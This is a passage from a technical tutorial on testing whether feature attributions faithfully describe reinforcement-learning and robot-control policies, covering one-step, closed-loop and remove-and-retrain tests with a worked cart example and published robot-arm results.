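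In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways and also reflected the scene. If gaps in general mattered to the agent, the highlighting should have followed the gap, but it did not. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Resetting or randomising the score made the agent perform worse, so it did depend on the display. But the highlighting stayed much the same under every change to the score, and its strength correlated only weakly with the loss of reward. Moving enemies closer to the player also did not make them more salient, although one might expect the agent to watch nearby enemies most.

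These results count against people's interpretations of saliency maps more than against the maps themselves. The agent may have learned to respond to a gap in only one part of the screen, in which case a map that does not highlight a shifted gap is accurate. A shifted wall may also be unfamiliar to the agent even though the rules of the game allow it, so keeping the sensor readings consistent does not guarantee a state like those in training.

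Atrey and colleagues warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the tester intended. These are easy to make with robots. Bending a simulated knee also moves the foot, which may end up inside the floor and produce a very large contact force at the next step. To avoid this, the tester would have to adjust the hip as well, and the test would then measure the effect of a change in posture rather than of the knee alone. If the policy also receives past readings, the tester has to simulate a plausible history.

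Consistency also prevents the test from separating redundant sensors. Moving the cart gives a change of 0.8 under all three policies, even the one that weights p by 12 and q by −10. To test a claim about a broken sensor, the tester should leave the simulated cart in place and give that sensor's output a fault the real sensor could have, such as a dead signal, a frozen value or a constant offset.

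### When the attribution and the test share a reference value

Most attribution methods also need a reference value, and a method has an advantage in a test that uses the same value. Chen and colleagues ranked each loan applicant's features by two kinds of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the most important. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking that treated features as independent.

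The score in Chen and colleagues' model is the logarithm of the odds of default, which is a weighted sum of the features, like the cart's action. Under independence, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times its deviation from its average, and replacing the feature with its average lowers the score by exactly this amount. The test therefore measures the same quantity as the attribution, so no other ranking could have done better. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for the result. It confirms that the ranking answers the applicant's question if the applicant can move features to their averages, but it isn't independent evidence that the method is better.

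The two tests below show the bias in both directions on the cart. The first replaces removed features with zero. The second replaces them with predicted values, which are zero for any feature that the remaining ones don't help predict. Both use the original policy at p = q = 0.4 and v = 0.6. The figures are normalised deletion areas, averaged over the possible orders of tied features, and higher is better.

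| Attribution | Test with zeros | Test with predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, features treated as independent | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Shapley, absent features inferred from present ones | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Each attribution scores higher than the other on the test that replaces removed features the same way it does. A paper that reported only one column could therefore present either as the more faithful. Integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP can all gain this advantage when a test uses the same baseline as the attribution. Tests that use noise similarly favour gradients.

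The attribution and the test can reasonably share a reference value if the claim is about that value. For example, if an engineer wants to know how the action would differ if the tank were at its normal pressure, both should use normal pressure. The bias matters when comparing methods, so every method that needs a baseline should then receive the same one, and at least one version of the test should use a replacement that none of the methods used.

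### Measuring how strange the altered inputs are

A tester can check how far each altered input lies from the states the agent visited. Looking at each feature separately isn't enough. With p = 0 and q = 0.4, both readings are perfectly ordinary, and only the combination is strange. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)},$$

where μ is the average of the recorded states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and how each pair varies together. Suppose the cart's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each position sensor has independent random errors of 0.01. Considering only the two position readings, the original state has a distance of about 0.8. Setting p to zero raises it to about 28, because the readings now differ by 0.4 and a normal difference is about 0.014. If the sensors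 agreed exactly in every recorded state, Σ would have no inverse, and the tester would have to check the rule p = q directly.

Mahalanobis distance works poorly when features follow a curve. For the evenly turning joint, the average sine and cosine are both zero, so a replacement with both set to zero has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though every real pair of values is one unit away from it. The tester can detect this by measuring the distance to the nearest recorded state. To decide what counts as far, the tester can measure the same distance for real states from episodes outside the reference set. Using neighbouring frames from the same episode instead would make the normal distances far too small.

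It helps to record the distance beside every point of the deletion and insertion curves. If most of the area under a curve comes from inputs with larger distances than 99 percent of held-out real states, the score may mainly reflect how the policy extrapolates. A large distance is only a warning, because the cart's original policy responds sensibly to the same input that makes the third policy lurch. Retraining the policy without the feature would remove the mismatch, but the test would then be of a different policy.

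Repeating the test with several reference values shows which conclusions depend on the choice. IMPACT-VLA compares four replacements on robot policies. The most useful set combines replacements that fail in different ways, such as the average, values taken from other states, predicted values and a consistent change in the simulator. Differences between the results can also be informative. If removing p alone changes the action by 0.8 but replacing it with a value predicted from q changes nothing, the policy uses p, and q contains the same information. If removing p alone has a much larger effect than removing p and q together, the policy is reacting to a conflict between them. If one attribution method beats another only when the test uses zeros, the report should limit the claim to tests that use zeros.

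## Running the agent with features removed

A one-step test ends once the policy has computed its altered action. A closed-loop test carries out that action, gives the policy the resulting observations with the feature still removed, and repeats this until the episode ends. It then measures the return or task success. Only a closed-loop test directly shows whether the agent needs a feature to do its job, and it can rank features differently from a one-step test.

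### What the cart does next

The cart starts at p = q = 0.4 and v = 0.6 on a frictionless track, with one feature held at zero throughout the run. Setting v to zero reduces the magnitude of the first action only from 1.1 to 0.8, but it removes the only damping. The remaining rule, a = −2p, makes the cart move like a weight on a spring, so it oscillates forever with an amplitude of √(0.4² + 0.6²/2) = 0.58. Setting p to zero reduces the magnitude of the first action from 1.1 to 0.3 and leaves only the damping, so the cart travels another 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 before it stops at 1.6.

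Which feature's removal does more harm depends on how the runs are scored. If success means resting on the mark after 30 seconds, both runs fail and the two features look equally important. If the reward is minus the squared distance from the mark, the swinging cart loses an average of 0.17 per second and the stranded cart loses 2.56. With a penalty on motor effort, the swinging cart scores worse than the stranded one because the swinging cart's motor runs constantly.

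The one-step and closed-loop rankings can also disagree. At p = 0.05 and v = 0.6, removing v changes the first action three times as much as removing p. In closed loop, however, the cart swings with an amplitude of 0.43 without v, while without p it stops 1.25 from the mark and loses about 17 times as much reward per second. Averaging the one-step changes over the whole run would rank p first, as the closed-loop test does, so a tester who samples only a few states is more likely to get the ranking wrong.

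The two other policies from the previous section, which drive the cart identically while its position sensors agree, produce more extreme cases.

| Policy | Set to zero | Change in first action | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(2p + 0.5v) | v | 0.3 | Swings for ever |
| −(2p + 0.5v) | p | 0.8 | Stops at 1.6 |
| −(p + q + 0.5v) | p | 0.4 | Returns to the mark |
| −(2p + 0.5v + 10(p − q)) | q | 4.0 | Returns to the mark |
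| −(2p + 0.5v + 10(p − q)) | p | 4.8 | Runs away to the right |
| −(2p + 0.5v + 10(p − q)) | p and q | 0.8 | Stops at 1.6 |

The change of 4.0 does no lasting harm because the policy without q is a = −(12p + 0.5v), which acts like a stiffer spring with the same damping. Without p, the policy is a = 10q − 0.5v, which pushes the cart away from the mark, and harder the farther it goes. The tester could not have predicted this difference from the sizes of the first changes, 4.0 and 4.8.

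### Why errors grow or fade

Trained controllers can amplify small disturbances or damp them out. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) tilted the torso of a simulated walking figure by 0.0005 degrees at the start of a run. After about 50 steps the runs had separated, and the total reward varied considerably. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, policies from two of three training algorithms brought the disturbed runs back together. With no controller, small disturbances neither grew nor shrank, so the sensitivity came from the policies.

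*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a policy trained to imitate an expert can make much larger errors when it runs than when it acts on the expert's recorded states. In some systems where disturbances die away by themselves, the errors of any smooth, deterministic imitator are larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Training on widely spread data avoids this worst case, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid it too.

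Error growth also varies within a task. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected action errors of a typical size into twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked whether they grew or decayed. In most states the trend was too weak or too uncertain to classify. Where it was clear, growth was more common than decay, and letting the policy react at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. A feature that shapes the action in a state where errors grow can therefore matter far more than its average one-step score suggests.

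One-step tests can underrate a feature for reasons other than compounding. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained policies on short state vectors that included a noisy reading of an object's position. Training with noise made them rely less on the reading. In a can-moving task, when the reading was shifted at recorded states, one type of policy responded only a quarter as strongly as a policy trained on clean readings. But when the reading was wrong by a constant amount throughout a run, the gripper's aim shifted by about 85 percent of the error. The closed-loop response exceeded the one-step response in all 15 policies that passed Malili's checks.

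In the recorded demonstrations, a person who could see the can steered the arm towards it, so the arm's position revealed where the can was. When the policy steers by a wrong reading of the can's position, the arm's position reflects the same error and no longer corrects it. This explanation also applies to other tasks and features. Recorded states come from runs in which the feature was working, so the other features contain information about it that is lost once the agent runs without it.

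Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, report an even wider gap for a robot-arm policy that received no readings of the arm's state. On recorded demonstrations, its error was about the same as the full policy's (0.93 to 1.03 times as large). But when run, it completed only 18 percent of one group of tasks, while the full policy completed almost 100 percent. On a group of longer tasks, it completed 2 percent and the full policy completed 85 percent. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same combination of low error on recorded data and poor performance when run in policies that rely on features merely correlated with the expert's actions.

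Tests on recorded states can still be useful. *WorldToken* (2026) compared 50 imitation policies and found a rank correlation of −0.98 between their action errors on recorded data and their success when run. However, the policies differed widely in quality, and the paper warns against using the trend to rank policies of similar quality. The trend may also not hold for comparisons of features within one policy.

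### The procedure

A closed-loop deletion or insertion test runs as follows.

1. Fix the score, the replacement, the starting states and the number of rollouts before looking at any result. A rollout is one run of the agent from a starting state to the end of the episode.
2. Run the intact policy from every starting state and store the random seeds.
3. For each set of removed features, restore the same starting states and seeds. Give the policy and the environment separate random-number generators, so that an extra draw by one does not shift the other's.
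4. At every step, read the sensors in the altered run, replace the removed features and pass the result to the policy. Do not reuse readings from the intact run, because they describe a situation the robot is no longer in.
5. Keep the features replaced for the whole episode to test a claim about permanent loss, or during one phase to test a claim about when the agent needs them.
6. Remove or restore features in the order of the ranking, as in a one-step test, with a fresh set of rollouts for each point on the curve.
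7. Subtract each altered run's score from that of the intact run with the same start, and average the differences.

The replacement values should reach only the policy. On many robots, a low-level controller uses the same joint readings to carry out the policy's commands, so corrupting the controller's copy tests more than the policy's use of them. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise of 2 centimetres to the arm position that one policy received, and the policy still completed 96 percent of its tasks. When they added the same noise to the controller's own estimate, success fell to 47 percent.

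The effect of a random replacement also depends on how often it changes. Malili notes that a policy can average out errors that vary independently from reading to reading, but not a constant offset. Drawing a new value at every step may therefore do less damage than drawing one value for the whole episode, and the report should state which the tester did. Some policies compute several actions from one set of readings, so a replacement can begin or end only when they next read their inputs.

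When a feature is removed for only one phase, the agent may recover afterward. If the cart loses p for the first two seconds, it drifts to 1.16, but it settles on the mark as usual once p is restored. The detour lowers the return but doesn't affect success after 30 seconds. With a tight deadline, the same detour would cause a failure.

Returns can be misleading when failures end an episode early. If every step carries a penalty, a robot that falls immediately may get a higher return than one that stays up until the end. Reporting episode length beside the return, or adding a fixed penalty for falling, makes these failures visible. A higher return after removing a feature may also be a real improvement, since de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that imitation policies can perform worse when they have access to more information.

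### How many rollouts are enough

Each rollout either succeeds or fails, so a single one gives little information about the success rate. At a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 independent rollouts and 2 points with 625. Using the same starting states for both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because difficult starts then affect both. The uncertainty can still be large. *CarryQ* (2026), which compares ways of encoding robot actions, used 80 paired starts in each of three settings, and its widest 95 percent interval for a difference in success rate ran from −3.75 to 13.75 points.

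Runs of the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. Cui and colleagues pooled 168,000 episodes and got an interval 0.4 points wide when they treated episodes as independent, but 4.7 points wide when they treated the task as the independent unit. Adding more runs of the same few tasks does little to narrow an interval that treats tasks as the independent unit.

Shared seeds help less once the runs diverge. For the walking figure in Young and Pugeault's study, any change, even to a feature that hardly affects the action, could lead to a different sequence of steps and a different reward. A lower score in one altered run is therefore not evidence that the feature matters. Simulators can also add differences. Cui and colleagues tested one policy that does not use the wrist camera, yet 30 of 2,000 episodes ended differently when they moved the camera. They declined to interpret any effect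 that small.

### A robot arm on thirty tasks

*IMPACT-VLA* applied closed-loop deletion and insertion to OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-arm policy trained by imitation. The policy receives views from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the arm's own state readings (proprioception) and a written instruction, and it computes eight actions at a time. The tests covered 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, ten each from the Spatial, Object and Goal groups.

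Each feature is a block, meaning one input during one phase of the task, such as the wrist camera during the approach. The method splits one successful run into phases wherever the average command to a joint or the gripper shifts abruptly, then moves each boundary to the nearest point at which the policy reads its inputs. Tasks had three to six phases, usually four or five, so with four inputs there were 12 to 24 blocks.

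A block's score is its Shapley value, with the probability of completing the task as the payoff. The method estimates this value from 128 random orders of the blocks. For each order, it runs the robot once with every block replaced, then again after restoring each block in turn. The main replacement is an average image, an average state vector or an empty instruction. A task with 20 blocks takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 rollouts, whereas the exact value would require the success rate of all 1,048,576 subsets.

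Since nobody knows the correct scores for a real robot policy, *IMPACT-VLA* checked the sampling on artificial games small enough to solve exactly. In one game, the blocks contributed independently; in another, early blocks affected the result only later; and in a third, blocks from different phases interacted. With 128 orders, the mean absolute error stayed below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the correct order stayed above 0.89. That is accurate enough to find the leading blocks but less reassuring for the rest, because a task's scores add up to at most 1, so 20 blocks average 0.05 or less. The check also covers only the sampling, not whether success with averaged inputs is a good measure of what the policy relies on.

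The most important input changed from one phase to the next in 25 of the 30 tasks. In Spatial tasks, the wrist camera mattered most early and proprioception later, while in Goal tasks the instruction mattered early. Some of the changes may be sampling noise, since small errors can swap the ranking of two inputs with similar scores.

The deletion test then replaced the top one to five blocks in each ranking and measured how much the agent's success fell. The insertion test kept only those blocks and measured how much success the agent regained. Higher values are better in both tests, and the ranges are 95 percent intervals.

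| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| *IMPACT-VLA* | 0.810 (0.746 to 0.861) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.163) |
| Shapley values within each phase, other phases intact | 0.796 (0.743 to 0.846) | 0.082 (0.035 to 0.144) |
| Leaving out one block at a time | 0.780 (0.697 to 0.851) | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) |
| One-step change in the action | 0.670 (0.548 to 0.777) | 0.030 (0.002 to 0.062) |
| Random | 0.278 (0.228 to 0.325) | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) |

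### How far the scores support the conclusion

*IMPACT-VLA* concludes that closed-loop attribution identifies what the task depends on more faithfully than one-step changes do. The comparison on the same tasks supports a difference between the two rankings, with intervals that exclude zero for both deletion and insertion. But the closed-loop ranking had an advantage because it was computed with the same replacement values, success measure and single starting state per task as the test. The one-step ranking describes changes in the action and was not meant to predict task success.

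It still did quite well, with a deletion score about three quarters of the way from the random ranking's score to the best ranking's. Computing this score takes no rollouts beyond the recorded run, so it may be the most useful number in the table for someone with limited compute.

The elaborate method's lead over simpler closed-loop methods is also uncertain. It did not clearly differ from Shapley values computed within each phase in either deletion or insertion. It clearly beat leaving out one block at a time, which needs far fewer rollouts, in insertion but not in deletion. The best insertion score was only 0.104. Keeping five blocks out of 12 to 24 seldom leaves the robot enough information to finish, so the lead in insertion comes from the minority of runs in which a few blocks were enough.

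A fairer comparison would rank the blocks with one kind of replacement and score them with another, from new starting states. *IMPACT-VLA* nearly had the data for this, since it recomputed the rankings with grey, blurred and noisy images as well as average ones. The rank correlations between the four versions ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, and their top three blocks overlapped by 86 to 93 percent, so the ranking would probably be similar with a different replacement. However, the paper describes alternatives only for the images and gives a single replacement each for proprioception and the instruction. If those stayed the same, half the blocks had the same replacement in all four versions, which would raise the agreement.

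### Compensation and recovery

Redundant inputs can hide a feature's importance in a closed-loop test too. The cart policy a = −(p + q + 0.5v) still reaches the mark without one of the position sensors, p or q, but not without both, so removing one sensor at a time gives each a score of zero. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between them, because adding either sensor when the other is missing lets the cart reach the mark.

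Two papers seem to disagree about how much OpenVLA-OFT relies on proprioception. *IMPACT-VLA* found that proprioception became important late in Spatial tasks. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui and colleagues completely corrupted the reported arm position, and success on the same group of tasks stayed at 97 percent. In their noise tests, the first action changed by only 2 to 7 percent of its usual size. The results may differ because Cui and colleagues left the cameras intact, so the images still showed where the arm was, whereas the Shapley value in *IMPACT-VLA* also counts cases in which the camera images are missing and only proprioception remains. *IMPACT-VLA* also replaced the entire state vector with an average, while the noise in *LIBERO-RIG* left the gripper reading clean. Both results can be right, but the one from Cui and colleagues is more relevant to an engineer who wants to know what happens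 if only the position report fails.

Other policies compensate for missing inputs to different degrees. When *ReViP* (2026) masked the state readings of the policy π0 on LIBERO, average success fell only from 94.2 to 90.5 percent. In the study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the policy without state readings failed most tasks on the same benchmark. The effect of removing an input also depends on the tasks. Without the instruction, their policy completed 97 percent of Object tasks but only 9 percent of Goal tasks, because the Goal tasks all use the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them.

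*IMPACT-VLA* examined whether later blocks compensate for missing earlier ones. Among block pairs whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, the later block's contribution to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier block was missing. This 3.3-fold increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because pairs were selected for having a later block that contributed more in the earlier one's absence. A repeat on fresh runs gives sounder evidence: 38 such pairs had an average interaction of −0.066 (interval −0.106 to −0.029), while control pairs stayed near zero.

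The paper also distinguishes behavioural recovery, where the later block brings the arm back towards its original path, from functional recovery, where it rescues the task. Among the overlapping pairs, 81 percent showed functional recovery and 23 percent behavioural recovery, even though the arm's average distance from its original path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres. In the control group, half the pairs showed behavioural recovery but only 19 percent functional recovery. Distance from the original path is therefore a poor measure of success, since an arm can take another route to the same result or return to its path and still drop the object.

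### What a lower return can mean

When removing a feature lowers the return, the cause may be the policy's reliance on that feature, its reaction to strange inputs, or an environment where small errors greatly reduce the return. The cart policy with the term 10(p − q) shows how strange inputs can cause the failure. With p held at zero, the policy pushes the cart away from the mark, and the difference between the sensor readings grows from 0.4 to 5.8 within a second. With both sensors removed, the cart just stops at 1.6, so the runaway comes from the disagreement between the readings.

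Inputs can differ from those seen in training even when every remaining sensor is correct. Suppose the original cart never went beyond 1 in training, but drifts to 1.6 when p is removed. The position given by q is then correct but unfamiliar to the agent. If the inputs were already far from the training states before performance began to fall, the fall is weak evidence that the agent relied on the feature.

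A forgiving environment has the opposite effect. Suppose the track has friction that slows the cart at a rate of 0.5v. With v removed, the cart moves exactly as the intact policy moved it on the frictionless track, so it settles on the mark. The policy still uses v, and removing v still changes the first action by 0.3, but the return barely falls. The type of command a robot takes can also reduce the effect of a perturbation. Cui and colleagues rotated the frame in which the arm carried out its commands, as a miscalibrated camera would. The average success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, which commands small displacements, fell from 97 to 67 percent. A policy that commands target positions stayed at 97 percent, possibly because the controller can keep correcting towards a fixed target. The two policies were also trained differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

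Restarting from saved states can help show where in a run a missing input causes failure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues took failed runs of their policy without state readings, saved the simulator just before the grasp, and let both that policy and the full policy continue. The full policy succeeded 94 percent of the time and the policy without state readings 6 percent, so the grasp was usually still possible despite the earlier errors. From matching points in the full policy's successful runs, the policy without state readings succeeded 39 percent of the time, so it struggled even when the full policy had done the approach. A tester can do the same with a removed feature by restoring it partway through a run. If the agent then succeeds, the task could still be completed from that point and the missing input was what held the agent back.

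### Floor effects

Once success reaches zero, removing more features cannot lower it. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), blacking out all the cameras brought success close to zero for every policy tested, so removing more features could not show whether they mattered. Blacking out only the fixed camera left three policies with success rates of 43 to 67 percent, high enough to compare the effects of removing other features. The same limit affected *IMPACT-VLA*, where removing the input ranked most important for an entire episode lowered success by 92 to 95 points, whichever of three methods had ranked the inputs.

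If the agent's score drops to zero after only a few features are removed, the deletion curve tests only the top of the ranking. An insertion curve starts near zero and may stay there until most of the features are restored. Partial credit helps, for example for reaching the object, lifting it and placing it, as does a return that measures distance from the goal. Removing features for shorter periods or replacing them with less disruptive values also keeps scores above zero. Scores near the maximum can hide a loss too, because a policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time may keep succeeding even when removing a feature makes its control worse. Harder starting states would reveal that loss.

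### Cost and real hardware

For the 30 tasks, the formula in *IMPACT-VLA* gives about 78,000 rollouts with one kind of replacement and 310,000 with all four. A simulator can run many of these at once. A real arm has to run them one at a time, so at 15 seconds each, the 2,688 rollouts for one task with 20 blocks would take 11 hours, plus the time to put the objects back. It is much faster to test only the few features whose one-step scores are large or whose failure would be dangerous, plus some low-ranked ones in case the one-step test missed something.

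Closed-loop tests on hardware also carry a physical risk, because they deliberately impair the controller. As the runaway cart showed, the first changes in the action do not indicate how severe the failure will become. The tester can begin in simulation, then compute the altered commands on the real robot without sending them to the motors, and then let the robot act on them for a short phase at reduced speed. Force limits, collision checks and the emergency stop must keep using the true readings. The results should count every stop by a person or a safety system as a separate outcome, because dropping those runs would remove the worst failures and make the removed feature look less important than it is.

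## Retraining the policy without the removed features

One-step and closed-loop tests give a trained policy inputs that did not occur in training, so part of any effect may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing feature. A retraining test avoids this problem by training a new policy without the feature and comparing its return with that of a policy trained on all the features. If the new policy's return is about as high, an agent can do the task without the feature. But the original policy may still have been using it, and most objections to retraining tests are based on this possibility.

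### Remove and retrain

The method comes from image classification. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Make separate datasets with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels replaced.
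3. Train a new classifier from random starting weights on each altered dataset, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same with a random ranking, which contains no information about the classifier.

A good attribution makes accuracy fall further than the random ranking does.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters by removing 90 percent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs at random. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but a classifier retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 percent. More than four fifths of the drop therefore came from the original classifier's reaction to the filler pixels rather than from lost information. With retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than ranking pixels at random.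 SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions from many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

To validate the test, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carry information about the label:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0).$$

Here z determines the label y, η is noise shared by all the inputs, and ε is noise private to each one. The vector **a** is zero except in its first four entries. They fitted a linear model and removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

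They concluded that the test without retraining was misleading, but the formula allows another interpretation. The shared noise is much larger than the signal, so a good linear model has to subtract it. Least squares generally does this by giving non-zero weights to the 12 uninformative inputs, which contain that noise. The fitted model therefore uses these inputs and fails when they are removed. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative inputs alone. Both results are correct, because the test without retraining is about the fitted model and the test with retraining is about the data.

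### A different model, and redundant inputs

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the attribution explained. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the removed inputs or other inputs may contain the same information.

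In the cart example, if the tester removes the first position sensor, p, and retrains, the new policy can learn a = −(2q + 0.5v) and earn the same return. The retraining test then misleadingly gives p the same score as the motor temperature, even though setting p to zero in the original policy changed the action by 0.8.

To deal with redundancy, Hooker and colleagues propose removing more and more inputs and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant copy is removed. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that if any one of several inputs is enough to separate two classes, accuracy falls only when all of them are gone, so ROAR still cannot distinguish between two attributions that rank those inputs in different orders.

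A retraining score also depends on the coordinates used to describe the state. Suppose the cart's policy received the average and difference of its two position readings instead of the readings themselves. The inputs would contain the same information, but removing the average alone would leave the new policy with no information about where the cart is. With the original readings, the tester had to remove both inputs to do this. Robot designers often make such choices, for example between joint angles and foot positions.

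### Information leaks from the gaps

Retraining also lets a new model learn from the pattern of removed inputs. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the tester greys it out. The retrained classifier can then answer correctly from the position of the grey patch, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

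They express the leak in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The tester wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third term offsets the second, but it is zero if the model can infer the mask from the altered image, as it can when every removed pixel is set to the same value and no remaining pixel has that value.

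The same leak can occur in control. An attribution computed state by state ranks p first when the cart is far from the mark, and v first when it is close and moving fast. If the tester overwrites the top feature in each state with a placeholder, the new policy can infer roughly where the cart is from which feature holds the placeholder.

Removing the same features in every state prevents the mask from leaking information about the state, because the mask never changes. It also makes placeholders unnecessary, since the tester can build a network with fewer inputs. However, the test can then evaluate only a single feature ranking for the whole policy. There is little alternative in reinforcement learning, because the new policy visits new states, and masking each one separately would require computing the old policy's attribution from the full state at every training step.

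Rong and colleagues instead fill the gaps with noisy linear estimates that make the mask hard to see. They found that this let them skip retraining with little change in the results, saving up to 99 percent of the computation. The technique relies on the properties of images, as Park and colleagues note, and a knee angle has no neighbouring pixels to estimate it from.

### Better scores from blurred attributions

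In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) base their critique on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. They blurred attribution maps without using the image or the classifier, so the blurred maps cannot contain more information about the classifier than the originals. Yet the blurred maps got better ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter improved scores in 74 of 81.

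An attribution can lose information about the model and still score better. Suppose two inputs are independent coin flips and the label equals the first. An attribution highlights the first or the second input, depending on the model. When it highlights the second, the tester removes that input, and the label can still be predicted from the first. A rule that always highlights the first input contains no information about the model, but it scores better because the tester always removes the input that determines the label.

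The blurring experiment is less conclusive than the example. The theorem limits how much information a map contains but not how accurate its ranking is, and smoothing a noisy estimate can make it more accurate. Some of the 76 improvements may therefore reflect more accurate rankings.

Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, choosing either scattered pixels or a single rectangle at random. After retraining, accuracy was 71 percent with scattered pixels removed and 28 percent with the rectangle removed. Neither mask depended on the classifier, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the removed area. ROAR (remove and retrain) gives compact masks better scores because the retrained classifier can use neighbouring pixels in place of scattered missing ones.

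Removing a family of related sensors from a robot's state vector is like cutting a compact hole in an image. An attribution that ranks all the position readings together may reduce performance more than one that ranks scattered sensors highly, regardless of which features the policy uses. The random sets in a control test should therefore have the same structure as the ranked ones. If the tester removes whole groups of sensors, the random sets should also consist of whole groups.

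### Keeping features instead of removing them

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) also found that three gradient-based methods scored worse than a random ranking under ROAR. The paper attributes this to ROAR's assumption that almost nothing useful remains once the top-ranked features are removed. A model rarely learns everything in its data, so removing the features that an accurate attribution ranks highest may still leave plenty for a new model to learn from.

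Some information can remain because ROAR removes features from the highest score down, leaving strongly negative ones until last. These are often informative, since evidence against one class is usually evidence for another. Ranking features by absolute score avoids this problem, as it does in a deletion test that measures distances.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. This "keep and retrain" test checks whether the named features are enough, and unnamed duplicates can no longer compensate for a bad ranking. With 90 percent of the pixels removed, the test ranked integrated gradients first on all three small image datasets, whereas ROAR ranked them first on one and last on another.

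Cai and colleagues count the consistent result in the new test's favour because theory predicts that integrated gradients should perform best. That is partly circular, since the test is meant to find out whether they do. It is more reassuring that a related test could also give integrated gradients a poor result, as it did on one large image model, SwinT, where they were almost indistinguishable from a random ranking.

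A related test retrains only the classifier's final layer, which keeps the tested model closer to the explained one. It uses 10 percent of the data and 10 percent of the training passes, and runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. Cai and colleagues tried it only on images. A similar test for a controller would freeze the hidden layers and relearn only the step from their outputs to the motor commands.

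Sarpong and Commey still count retraining among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. They add that the resources it requires have limited it to small-scale use.

### A retraining test for a controller

Control policies are usually small networks, but training them by reinforcement learning is less reliable than training a classifier, so the retraining procedure has to allow for that.

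1. Choose the sets of features before training: the top-ranked groups, all the others, and several random sets with the same number of groups.
2. Build each network without the removed inputs.
3. Decide whether the critic loses the inputs too. If it does, a poor result may mean only that the critic could not guide the learning. Leaving it the full state isolates what the policy itself needs.
4. Use the same reward, algorithm, number of training steps and starting states for every set. Train new policies with all the inputs as well, because the original may have been a lucky run.
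5. Train each set with several random seeds, and report the failures along with the average.

### A four-legged robot with fewer senses

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested both the top-ranked features and the remainder on a simulated A1, a four-legged robot. Its full policies received 64 inputs in nine groups. To rank the features, the researchers computed integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, took absolute values, and summed them over all the motor commands. They then set below-average values to zero, summed the rest over the whole movement, and averaged over the inputs in each group.

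Four groups accounted for about 80 percent of the total: joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's linear velocity, and its angular velocity. Foot positions, foot contacts, body position, joint torques and joint velocities made up the rest. The same groups had the largest shares in policies from separate training runs, on rough ground and at different stepping rates.

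Yu and colleagues then trained new policies on the leading features for each skill. The percentages compare both these policies and policies trained only on the five lower-ranked feature groups with the full policies.

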